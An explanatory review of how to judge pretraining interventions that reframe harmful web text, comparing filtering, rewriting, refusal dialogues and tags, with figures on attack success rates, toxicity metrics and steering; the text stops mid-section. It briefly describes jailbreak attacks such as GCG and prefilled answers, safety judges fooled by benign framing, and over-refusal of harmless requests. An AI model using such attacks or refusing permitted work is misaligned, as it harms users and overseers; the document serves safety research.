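# Which outcome should decide whether a pretraining stance intervention succeeded

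## What a pretraining stance intervention changes and what can be measured afterwards

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the web. Some of that text contains insults, threats, incitement or instructions for hurting people. A pretraining stance intervention keeps the subject matter but changes its framing, voice or labelling, so that the model learns about the material without learning to imitate it. Reframed text is harmful source text that has been rewritten to explain, criticise or give context to the original.

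It is hard to tell whether a pretraining stance intervention worked by counting harmful outputs, because a model that never learned a harmful subject can produce as little harmful text as one that learned it in a critical voice. The two models would probably behave differently if someone asked them to spot a veiled threat in a message, tried hard to extract the harmful content, or trained them further.

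Pretraining produces the base model, which continues whatever text it receives and doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant through instruction tuning on example conversations, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and sometimes reinforcement learning. For post-training, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how documents about AI behaviour shape a model, used 2.15 million conversations (150,000 about safety) and 270,000 preference pairs (26,000 about safety). Developers do most of their safety work during post-training. A stance intervention happens during pretraining, and its advocates suspect that safety training added later has only a superficial effect.

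### The Safety Pretraining recipe

Much of the direct evidence goes back to one recipe. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) scored web text for harmfulness, then treated it differently according to the score.

The scale runs from 0, for text that suits any audience, to 5, for hate speech, violent threats and instructions for illegal acts. A 1 covers mild profanity or a passing mention of alcohol, and a 3 covers stereotypes, non-graphic sexual content and brief mentions of weapons or self-harm. GPT-4o-mini graded a sample of FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. For the full corpus, the researchers used two graders that cost less to run, a 7-billion-parameter language model and a small fine-tuned classifier. They kept the higher of the two scores because they preferred false alarms to misses.

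This rubric mixes topic with attitude. Read literally, it gives a 3 to a sober news report that mentions a weapon. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) points out that keyword filters make a similar mistake when they treat medical discussion of self-harm as harmful intent. Its taxonomy sorts harmful webpages by intent into "Topical" and "Toxic". Maini and colleagues' scores do not make this distinction, so their rewriting step included pages without a hostile voice as well as hostile ones.

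Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, rewrote text with scores from 1 to 3 as educational material. The twelve prompts specified formats such as a podcast episode, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child, mostly for middle-school pupils. They required the model to keep the core ideas, to explain alongside each sensitive idea why it is sensitive, and to make every sentence harmless when read alone. Early prompts for a summary with a disclaimer produced over-sanitised text with details missing, and prompts for a teacher's script worked better. The resulting data set, SafeWeb, contains 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

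One example in the paper rewrites the caption of an archive photograph, which identifies a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920 and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about an old picture, and a parent explains that it recalls a painful time when people did terrible things to others, often out of racism. The caption did not endorse the lynching, so the rewrite moved the text from neutral to critical. The printed opening of the conversation also omits the city, the year and the souvenir trade, despite the instruction to keep the core ideas. An instruction to preserve knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge survived, and only a test of the trained model can show whether it did.

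Maini and colleagues judged that rewriting was not enough for text with a score of 4 or 5. They converted this text into RefuseWeb, a set of dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely declines, gives a reason and, where possible, offers an alternative. They then turned the dialogues into third-person articles like those on an ethics blog or a school website, which make up the Moral Education set.

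The last ingredient is a special marker for potentially unsafe content. The researchers inserted it at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. They left the wording otherwise unchanged. When the finished model generates text, a procedure called SafeBeam can use the marker. It keeps several candidate continuations, computes the probability that the marker comes next in each, discards the half with the highest probabilities, and continues with the most likely of the rest.

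All this went into models with 1.7 billion parameters. They use the design of SmolLM2, an existing small model, and were trained on its mixture of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The model card for *SafeLM-1.7B*, locuslab's public release, lists 600 billion training tokens. These models are very small by 2026 standards, so their results are better treated as reasons to run the experiment on larger models than as predictions of the outcome.

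### Which part of the recipe changes the stance

Rewriting is the plainest stance intervention. The refusal dialogues demonstrate a behaviour, and a model could learn to decline requests without changing its view of the subject. Moral education articles are a mixed case. They are critical prose about harmful topics, but their prompt emphasises the ethical principle over the particular request, so they are likely to retain less of the original content.

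Tags count as a stance intervention because they label harmful material, but the model still trains on that material in its original hostile voice. SafeBeam is a method for generating text from a trained model. It doesn't change the training data, and anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can leave it out.

These distinctions matter because researchers have mostly tested the components together. Maini and colleagues' main result, a fall in attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%, is for the whole bundle. The checkpoint that locuslab released combines rewriting, refusals and moral education. A follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), tested the full bundle and a version without tags, but that version still contains refusals. A model with rewriting alone appears only in the original paper, in a comparison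 that adds one component at a time. The paper reports general benchmark scores for that model and one safety figure, taken after fine-tuning on mathematics. Neither paper gives a rewriting-only result for the base model's completions, recognition of harm or resistance to attack, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on stance alone.

Even a clean rewriting-only result would leave open whether the cleaner wording or the added criticism caused the change. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrote hate speech to remove the toxic wording and preserve the meaning, without adding a critical voice. They then fine-tuned existing models on the result. For GPT2-XL, an older open model, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.42 to 0.18. This may not transfer to pretraining from scratch, but it suggests that cleaner wording alone could explain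 a drop in toxic output after reframing. An experimenter who wants to credit the critical voice should therefore also train a model on politely worded text that criticises nothing.

The opposite design keeps the original wording and adds criticism beside it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a language model read each pretraining text up to a pause point and write short reflections on it in the first and third person. The reflections cite a written charter wherever the text touches on themes such as violence or deception. The annotating model is told to treat fiction about conflict as storytelling and reporting on harm as journalism, but to cite the charter in both cases. The model being pretrained sees the harmful voice and the commentary together, so the design could help separate the effect of adding criticism from the effect of removing the hostile wording.

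### The comparison models

Judging whether reframing worked requires at least three models with the same architecture and token budget: one trained on the raw data, one on the data with the harmful text removed, and one on the data with the harmful text reframed. Comparing the reframed model with the raw-data model shows whether reframing changed anything. Comparing it with the filtered model shows whether keeping the subject matter was worthwhile, because if the reframed model does no better, rewriting the text had no benefit over removing it. Without the filtered model, researchers cannot distinguish the two cases at the start of this section, a model that is ignorant of the harmful material and one that has learned about it critically.

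Maini and colleagues trained all three. Their filtered model saw only text with a score of 0, and their rewriting-only model saw that text plus rewritten versions of text with scores of 1 to 3. The rewriting-only and raw-data models are not perfectly matched, because the rewriting-only data has a critical voice and also lacks the worst material, the text with scores of 4 and 5, whether raw or rewritten. In a stricter pair, the training data would differ only in whether the text with scores of 1 to 3 was raw or rewritten.

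Sam and colleagues instead varied when the interventions started. They introduced them at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or not at all. The model without interventions is a filtered model, since it trained on safe text throughout, and none of the four main settings includes a model trained on raw data. A later start also means fewer synthetic tokens, which they acknowledge as a limitation, though they note that safety did not rise or fall steadily with the number of synthetic tokens.

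Deleting text from a corpus also leaves the model with less to train on, which is a confounder that a study can easily control for by deleting the same amount of unrelated text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small BERT-style models, which fill in missing words, on a corpus of about 100 million words and measured their preference for stereotyped sentences. Deleting toxic sentences reduced bias markedly and hurt performance slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. The drop in performance therefore came from having less text, and the fall in bias came from removing toxicity. When they had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, and they suspect that the rewriting model introduced its own style and biases.

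I would not apply the bias figures to a generative model pretrained on reframed text, because the rewrites changed wording without adding criticism, and stereotype preference is a different outcome from harmful generation. The controls do apply to a reframing study, which could delete a matching amount of harmless text and also put harmless text through the same rewriter to see how much of the effect comes from the rewriter's prose alone.

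### When to test, and what to score

Researchers can compare the models at four points. The base model does not reliably answer requests, so Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into unfinished passages for it to complete. After instruction tuning, the models can respond to direct requests, and the researchers used harmful ones from the standard collections HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. All their models went through nearly the same tuning, including safety examples, but the tagged models also received a small share of tagged completions.

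The third point at which to measure is after further fine-tuning. Both groups used benign fine-tuning, which is training on harmless data with no intent to weaken safety, here the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Neither ran the harsher test of adversarial fine-tuning, which aims to restore harmful knowledge or behaviour. Finally, a model can be tested with attacks through its prompts. Sam and colleagues used GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that makes a given model more likely to comply when added to a request. Reports should also state the decoding method at every point. With ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues' safest models were mostly those in which the interventions started after 20% or 60% of pretraining, but with SafeBeam, starting at 0% usually worked best.

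Any of four outcomes could decide whether the intervention succeeded. The first is that the model produces little harmful text when nobody is trying to make it. The second is that it keeps its knowledge of harmful subjects and its detection ability, which is how accurately the model, or a simple classifier applied to its internal activations, distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. The third is resistance to elicitation, a deliberate attempt to bring out knowledge or behaviour that the model does not show by default. The fourth is persistence, which is how much of the effect remains after a stated amount and kind of later training.

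Much of the evidence on these outcomes comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts on which a judge finds that the model produced the harmful content. Despite the name, researchers also use it where there is no attack beyond the harmful prompt itself. *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

$$ASR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n$$

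where N is the number of prompts and s_n is 1 if the judge counts prompt n as a success and 0 otherwise.

ASR then depends on the judge, which is usually another model. Maini and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier with lightly modified rules, one of which excludes text that only analyses or discusses the harmful behaviour. That rule is reasonable, since a history lesson about propaganda should not count as propaganda. But it also means a model can lower its ASR just by discussing harm critically, as its reframed training text did, regardless of what else it could be made to say.

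Automated judges are also unreliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared them with human majority votes on 596 completions. A dedicated safety classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful completions, but only 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful, so it would overstate the true rate by about a sixth. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. When the experimenters put benign framing around the unchanged harmful text, the chat models reversed their verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases. This is a problem for stance interventions because reframed text teaches benign framing. Such a judge could rate a model as safer just because it had learned to put a warning before dangerous instructions.

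The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak whose attack success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet under a ChatGPT judge. A reframing study therefore needs to use the same judge for both models, and preferably a sample of human labels as well.

Harm can come from a person who uses the model as a tool (misuse) or from the model's own dispositions, without a user who wants it (misalignment). The standard benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure misuse. A model could refuse every request and still behave badly on a task where nobody had asked for anything harmful.

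## Judging by how often the model produces harmful text unprovoked

A base model's default output should reflect the mix of text in its training data. *Towards Safer Pretraining* found that about 4% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, promote some kind of harm. A model that imitated Common Crawl perfectly and started from a blank page would write something harmful about 4% of the time. A stance intervention replaces the harmful pages with critical ones, so the most direct effect to expect is a drop in this rate. Researchers can check for that drop by letting the model write without a prompt and reading the output.

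The base model is the best place to measure this, because post-training hides the difference. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) put direct harmful requests to three instruction-tuned models of the same size: one with ordinary pretraining, one with their own pretraining method, and SafeLM, the public model built with the Safety Pretraining recipe. All three had attack success rates near zero, so testing only at that stage couldn't show which model had the safer pretraining.

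Default behaviour also matters for its own sake, because most people who use a model aren't attacking it. If an autocomplete tool produces a hateful sentence, the user sees it without having done anything to provoke it.

### No prompt, a neutral prompt and a harmful opening

"Unprovoked" can mean that the model gets no prompt or that it gets a neutral one. Researchers often fail to distinguish these tests from a third, in which the prompt is the opening of a harmful text. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran all three tests in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* on models including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their measures are still useful, although the models are outdated.

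RealToxicityPrompts took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had language models continue the first half. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, estimated the probability that each half and each continuation was toxic, which it defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Text with a probability of 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

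The researchers drew 25 continuations for every prompt. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and describes how bad the worst output tends to be. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. If t_ik is the score of continuation k for prompt i, and there are N prompts, then

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\, t_{ik}$$

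$$\text{toxicity probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\max_{k}\, t_{ik} \ge 0.5\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with three prompts and four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores | Highest | Any toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | yes |
| B | 0.12, 0.31, 0.07, 0.20 | 0.31 | no |
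| C | 0.90, 0.71, 0.85, 0.66 | 0.90 | yes |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.31 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.61, and the toxicity probability is 2/3, or 0.67. Only 5 of the 12 continuations (42%) are toxic. Prompts A and C count the same in the toxicity probability, although the model produced one toxic continuation for A and only toxic continuations for C.

Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 outputs is toxic, so it can be high even when toxic outputs are rare. GPT-2 without a prompt had a toxicity probability of 0.33. If p is the chance that a single output is toxic, then 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.33, which makes p about 1.6%. An attack success rate usually describes single outputs, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a toxicity probability. Because the rate per output is so low, an experimenter would need roughly 3,000 unprompted outputs from each model to reliably detect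 a fall from 1.6% to 0.8%. This may be one reason researchers prefer prompts that provoke more harm.

The choice of prompt changes how effective an intervention appears. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on different selections of web text and repeated the tests. These are the toxicity probabilities:

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
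| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Further training with toxicity labels, run with the "non-toxic" label | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

Non-toxic training cut the figure by almost three quarters without a prompt, about half with non-toxic prompts and a third with toxic ones. An experimenter could honestly report any of these as the effect on toxic output. The version trained on toxic text was also more toxic with no prompt than with a non-toxic one, presumably because the prompt steered it towards ordinary prose. Generation without a prompt therefore seems the most direct test of what a model imitates by default.

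The labels in the last row had little effect. They loosely resemble the harmfulness tags in Safety Pretraining, but they appeared only once, at the start of each document, and were introduced late, in a short extra round of training. This result is therefore weak evidence about tags that a model sees throughout pretraining.

Neutral prompts are hard to find. Gehman and colleagues drew equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About half of the full sentences were toxic, but only some 22,000 of the first halves were, so more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are openings of toxic sentences. Some end on an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", which makes an insult more likely even though the prompt doesn't contain one.

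HAVOC, a newer benchmark from *Towards Safer Pretraining*, has a similar problem. Its 10,376 openings come from web pages, each cut at a point chosen to maximise the risk of a toxic continuation. When six open base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters continued them, the judge labelled the result toxic for 9.64% of the safe openings and 76.23% of the toxic ones. The lower figure probably overstates how often these models produce toxic text from ordinary prose. The higher figure has a different flaw, because the judge labelled the opening and the continuation together. A model that answered a hateful opening with mild criticism could still get a toxic label because of the opening.

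A fairer neutral test of a stance intervention would draw openings at random from harmless pages that none of the models saw in training. Some should come from pages on sensitive subjects, such as a news report on a riot, because that is where a critical voice and a hostile one would produce different text.

### What the SafeLM base-model test measured

Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as unfinished passages for their base models. In an invented example, "Write a threatening message to my colleague" would become "This is the message I sent to frighten my colleague:". Such prompts already introduce a harmful text, so they belong with the toxic openings, not the neutral prompts. Neither Maini and colleagues nor Sam and colleagues, who reused the prompts, report how often the base models produced harmful text from neutral prompts or from no prompt. The best-known stance intervention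 therefore lacks the test that most closely fits the claim about imitation.

In their text, Maini and colleagues give an attack success rate of 44% for standard pretraining and 11% for safety pretraining. The accompanying chart has three bars:

| Base model and decoding | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% |

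The 11% rate depends on SafeBeam, the tag-based decoding method. Without it, safety pretraining cut the rate to 28.8%, a reduction of about a third instead of three quarters. The 28.8% figure is the relevant one for a claim about what the model imitates, since SafeBeam filters what the model would otherwise have written. But that figure reflects training on refusal dialogues and moral education articles as well as reframed text.

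The harmful openings make the test more demanding in one respect. A faithful imitator would continue in the voice of the passage, as such passages do on the web, so a model has to abandon that voice to score well. Sam and colleagues found that, with ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text did worse on this test than every model that had received the interventions. Removing the harmful text was evidently not enough to stop a model from finishing a harmful passage. The same model might well do best without a prompt, where it has little harmful text to imitate, and a researcher who reported only that result would choose the wrong model as the best. Steering two models away from toxic output can even reverse their order again, as the next section discusses.

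### Ignorance, refusal or a changed stance

A model might produce no harmful outputs because it is ignorant of the subject, because it takes a critical stance toward it, or because it has learned to refuse anything about it.

Pairs of questions about the same facts can separate them. During the Black Death, crowds in Europe accused Jews of poisoning wells and massacred them. A tester could ask one question about where the accusation came from and what followed, and then request a leaflet that accuses a minority today of poisoning the water. The expected answers are these:

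| Model | Question about the history | Request for the leaflet | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web model | Explains it | Writes it | 1 |
| Ignorant | Gets it wrong | Produces muddled text that the judge doesn't count | 0 |
| Refuses the subject | Declines | Declines | 0 |
| Changed stance | Explains it and says that the accusation was false | Declines, or writes about such leaflets critically | 0 |

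For a base model, the tester would rewrite both prompts as unfinished passages. The prompts should share as much vocabulary as possible, so that a model isn't credited with judgement for reacting to the word "poison". Results from a pair still can't prove that the model's stance changed, since it could have learned from refusal dialogues to decline this kind of request without having a settled attitude to the subject.

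Scoring the pairs together shows whether a model writes fewer leaflets only because it knows less. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the raw-data model answers 90 of the harmless questions correctly and writes 18 leaflets, while the treated model answers 50 correctly and writes 10. The attack success rate falls from 18% to 10%. But if each model writes leaflets only on subjects where it answers the harmless question correctly, both write them for 20% of those subjects (18 of 90 and 10 of 50). The whole drop therefore comes from the treated model's weaker knowledge, not from any change in its willingness to write propaganda.

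Li and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the same fact can answer both a harmless question and a harmful one. It contains invented facts about which compounds, alone or in pairs, lead to which health outcomes. Asking what a compound does counts as harmless, even if the answer is heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. Asking which compound causes heart failure counts as harmful.

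Removing every text that mentioned an unsafe outcome produced a model on which attacks almost never succeeded, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%. Anyone who looked only at the attacks would call this the safest way to prepare the data and miss the lost accuracy. These models had just 135 million parameters and learned from text built on templates, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of what would happen with web data. The design would still work well in other studies, and a reframing study could use it with real subjects.

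The same experiment suggests that default behaviour can be misleading. After instruction tuning, all the models refused direct harmful requests, but an attack that supplied the first words of the answer succeeded in 43% of cases against a model trained on rewritten text and almost never against the model that had seen no unsafe outcomes.

Ignorance is a poor explanation of SafeLM's base-model result, because the model that had seen only safe text was the most likely to be ignorant, and it did worst. Refusal is harder to rule out, because a base model trained on refusal dialogues could produce similar refusals when given a harmful request. Maini and colleagues could help test this with their existing outputs by counting how many of the harmless completions were refusals, how many discussed the subject critically and how many changed the subject.

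### Refusing harmless requests

Blanket refusal should show up as over-refusal, meaning the model declines harmless requests. After instruction tuning, Maini and colleagues tested for this with 300 prompts from PHTest, a collection of harmless requests on controversial or harmful-sounding topics. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refusing or fully refusing. The second category is useful here because if a model tries to answer but lacks the knowledge, its answers should fall there.

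Maini and colleagues contradict themselves about how safety pretraining affects helpfulness. In the introduction, they mention modest effects through over-refusal and refer to their results section. There, they write that safety pretraining doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness, and in the chart's caption they credit it with making the model more helpful.

SafeBeam may explain the discrepancy. The PHTest chart compares standard with safety pretraining and has no bar for SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues tested over-refusal with both ordinary sampling and SafeBeam, using harmless requests from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Models that received the interventions early complied slightly more often with ordinary sampling but refused slightly more often with SafeBeam, although a larger share of the answers they did give with SafeBeam was helpful. If the PHTest models behaved in the same way,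 the statements in the introduction and the results could both be true, each for a different decoding method. The paper's lowest attack success rate and its finding of no downside would then describe different systems.

Neither test can rule out blanket refusal. Most Alpaca requests are unrelated to harmful subjects, so a model that declined every question about extremism would still do well on them. PHTest is more relevant, but 300 prompts give only a rough estimate. If both models refused about 10% of them, a difference of up to five percentage points could easily be due to chance. Both tests also measure instruction-tuned models, whose refusals come partly from post-training, so they can't show why the base model produced less harmful text.

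### Text about harm and harmful text

All of these counts depend on a judge that can tell harmful text from text about harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* makes this distinction by sorting web pages into three classes. Safe pages have nothing to do with the harms it lists. Topical pages discuss a harm without promoting it, such as a news report on a violent event or a study of conspiracy theories. Toxic pages promote a harm or explain how to commit it. In FineWeb, the source of Maini and colleagues' harmful text, 10.6% of the sampled pages were topical and 3.9% were toxic.

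Reframed text is designed to discuss harmful subjects without endorsing them, and a model that learned from it should write more text of this kind, which is the hardest for automatic judges to classify. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, 80% of the pages that Perspective API flagged were toxic, and it caught 51% of the toxic pages. For GPT-4o with a detailed prompt, the figures were 87% and 79%. They dropped to 73% and 61% on hate and violence, which the researchers attribute to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it. They also trained a smaller classifier on GPT-4o's labels, and most of its false alarms were on the same kind of page.

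One problem is that judges react to single words. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers overrate text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and text in African American English. When they compared Perspective API's scores with their own judgement, the correlation was 0.83 for web documents but only 0.65 for text written by GPT-2. General language models can make cruder mistakes. Maini and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B, which they later used for rewriting, as a grader of harmfulness. It gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, apparently because the article joked about the sun's radiation.

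These errors would hide some of the benefit of reframing. Suppose that a raw-data model and a reframed model each write 1,000 texts. The first produces 100 toxic texts and 50 topical ones, and the second produces 40 toxic texts and 250 topical ones. A judge that catches 80% of toxic text and wrongly flags 10% of topical text would flag 85 texts from the first model and 57 from the second. The number of flagged texts would fall by only 33%, although the number of toxic texts fell by 60%.

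Judges that miss harmful text when it is framed as benign make the opposite error and would exaggerate the benefit. People labeling a sample by hand also need the three classes. With only "safe" and "unsafe" to choose from, they would have to group a history of lynching with either a cake recipe or a threat.

Three labels make default output a more informative test. Filtering by Maini and colleagues' rubric should make both toxic and topical text rarer, because the rubric also gives high scores to sober discussion of harm. Successful reframing should make toxic text rarer but topical text more common, because the model still writes about lynching or extremism when the context calls for it. An experimenter could look for this difference in a few thousand unprompted outputs from each model, which would take little compute compared with pretraining.

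## Judging by retained knowledge and the ability to recognise harm

Filtering already reduces the harmful text that a model writes unprovoked, and it requires little more than a classifier and a threshold. Rewriting takes far more compute because a language model has to generate the new text. If both methods lead to the same low rate of harmful output, rewriting needs another benefit to justify the extra compute, and the obvious candidate is preserving knowledge that the model would lose through deletion. Maini and colleagues give this as their reason for rewriting, because deletion could also remove historical facts and scientific information.

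By this criterion, a stance intervention succeeds if the reframed model retains more knowledge of harmful subjects than the filtered model and recognises harm better, without producing more harmful text. The last condition is essential because a model trained on the raw data might well do best on knowledge and recognition, and anyone who ranked models by those alone could then conclude that the data needed no intervention.

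One objection is that a developer could delete the harmful text and teach the model to recognise harm later. Whether that works depends on how well later training can make up for what the model didn't learn from the deleted text.

### What deletion costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured that loss in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. They pretrained the models on versions of two public datasets, C4 (a cleaned web crawl from 2019) and the Pile (a combination of 22 sources such as books, code and research papers). They scored every document for toxicity with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold. They also trained a model on C4 without its least toxic documents, which they call an inverse filter.

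To measure toxic generation, they sampled continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and of prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from three collections of offensive and hateful statements and tested it on new ones. The score was the AUC, which is the chance that a model rates a random toxic text as more toxic than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the average percentage changes from the unfiltered C4 model:

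| Version of C4 | Share of text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents removed | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Documents above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Documents above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Documents above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 |

Filtering halved toxic generation and reduced identification by only 5% on average, but the loss varied widely by dataset. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements about minority groups, the strictest filter lowered the AUC only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, which contains examples designed to be difficult, the AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The filtered model could still identify most toxic text, but it did much worse on the cases where a content moderator would most need help.

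The strictest filter also removed 39% of the training text, so a smaller data set could in principle explain the loss. The absence of toxic text is a more likely explanation, because identification improved when the researchers removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity, and improved by 1.8% when they applied a quality filter that removed more than half of C4. The small differences in the table are less reliable than the large ones, because the researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per data set. On the Pile, the strictest filter reduced identification by less (2.7%), but it also reduced toxic generation by less (31.1%).

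These figures are relevant to the objection about later teaching because every model was fine-tuned for 10,000 steps on each task before the test. This brought the filtered model close to the others on ToxiGen, but not on DynaHate. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise a model's ability to identify toxic text during pretraining, because other methods can reduce toxic generation afterwards. This is a strong argument for the criterion, but it assumes that those methods work well on a model that has learned from toxic text.

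### Adding toxic forum posts to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the team behind *Beyond Safe Data*, tested that assumption in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained on each mixture twice, with different random seeds.

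For the detection test, the researchers gave each model four worked examples and asked it whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, "yes" or "no". Accuracy rose steadily with the share of forum posts. They also trained linear probes (simple classifiers applied to internal activations), one for each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the clean one (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The 25% model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, which is a more useful change than the higher average.

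They then used activation steering, which shifts the activations of the 30 chosen heads along the direction that separates toxic from harmless text while the model generates text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% forum posts. Toxicity is Perspective API's rating, from 0 to 100, of continuations of ToxiGen prompts. Loss is the prediction error on ordinary web text, and a rise means steering has damaged the model's general ability.

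| Steering | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% model | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 8.19 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 10% model is worse than the clean model, so a tester who judged by default output would reject it. With medium steering, its toxicity is less than a third of the clean model's. Part of that advantage comes with a higher loss, but the 10% model with weak steering has both lower toxicity and lower loss than the clean model with medium steering.

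The order also reversed on RealToxicityPrompts. The 10% model scored 46.08 by default, against 31.15 for the clean model, but 14.28 against 20.41 under medium steering. After preference training, the 10% model also scored lower on ToxiGen, at 27.45 against 38.86 for the clean model. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the two were almost level (39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the 10% model). The benefit therefore depends on which method a developer uses after pretraining.

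### Why toxic data might make toxicity easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions and so has to let their directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for, say, medical language, steering away from toxicity also disturbs what the model writes about medicine. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

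$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature shares nothing with the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as one of them.

They measured this in a toy transformer with four dimensions, which learned twelve artificial sequences. Twelve directions can't all be perpendicular in four dimensions, and the lowest possible average entanglement is about 0.43. The researchers made some of the sequences rare in the training data. The rare sequences were more entangled than the rest at first, but their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as they became more common. By analogy, a model that has seen very little toxic text would represent toxicity in a direction shared with unrelated concepts.

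This explanation is plausible, but the evidence from the larger models is indirect. In Olmo-1B, Li and colleagues measured how accurately probes could detect toxicity, not how much its direction overlaps with others. The losses in the table also fit the explanation poorly. If the toxicity direction is less entangled in the 10% model, steering should damage that model less, but medium steering raised its loss by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the clean model. The same strength setting may shift the 10% model more, which would resolve the conflict, but the experiment doesn't settle that. The steering result holds whether or not the explanation is right.

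Detection and control also stopped improving together at higher doses. Detection kept improving as the share of forum posts rose to 25%, but toxicity under steering was lowest at 10% and increased after that. A developer who chose the mixture with the best detection would not have chosen the one that was easiest to control.

### From raw toxic text to reframed text

Li and colleagues' experiment supports the criterion because it links familiarity with toxic text to a practical benefit. It gives much less support to reframing as a way to meet that criterion, because the forum posts kept their original wording and hostile voice, so the experiment didn't test a stance intervention.

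This measure could even count against rewriting. Every rewritten sentence had to be harmless on its own, so a model that learned about racial abuse only from such text would have read many explanations of why abuse is wrong but perhaps no example of it. If a model must have seen abuse to recognise it, rewriting could leave the same gap as deletion. Methods that keep the original wording and add a label or comment would avoid this problem.

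Li and colleagues included two earlier labelling methods among their comparisons. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each training text, and the other adds a sentence calling the text toxic or non-toxic. At test time, the prompt contains the harmless label. With the sentence labels, toxicity was 18.99 on ToxiGen, far below the clean model's 41.40, but 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, only slightly below the clean model's 31.15. These figures measure only toxic output, so they don't show whether labels help a model recognise harm.

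### What the SafeLM experiments say about knowledge

The most direct evidence on knowledge after reframing comes from Sam and colleagues, who ran seven general benchmarks on their models:

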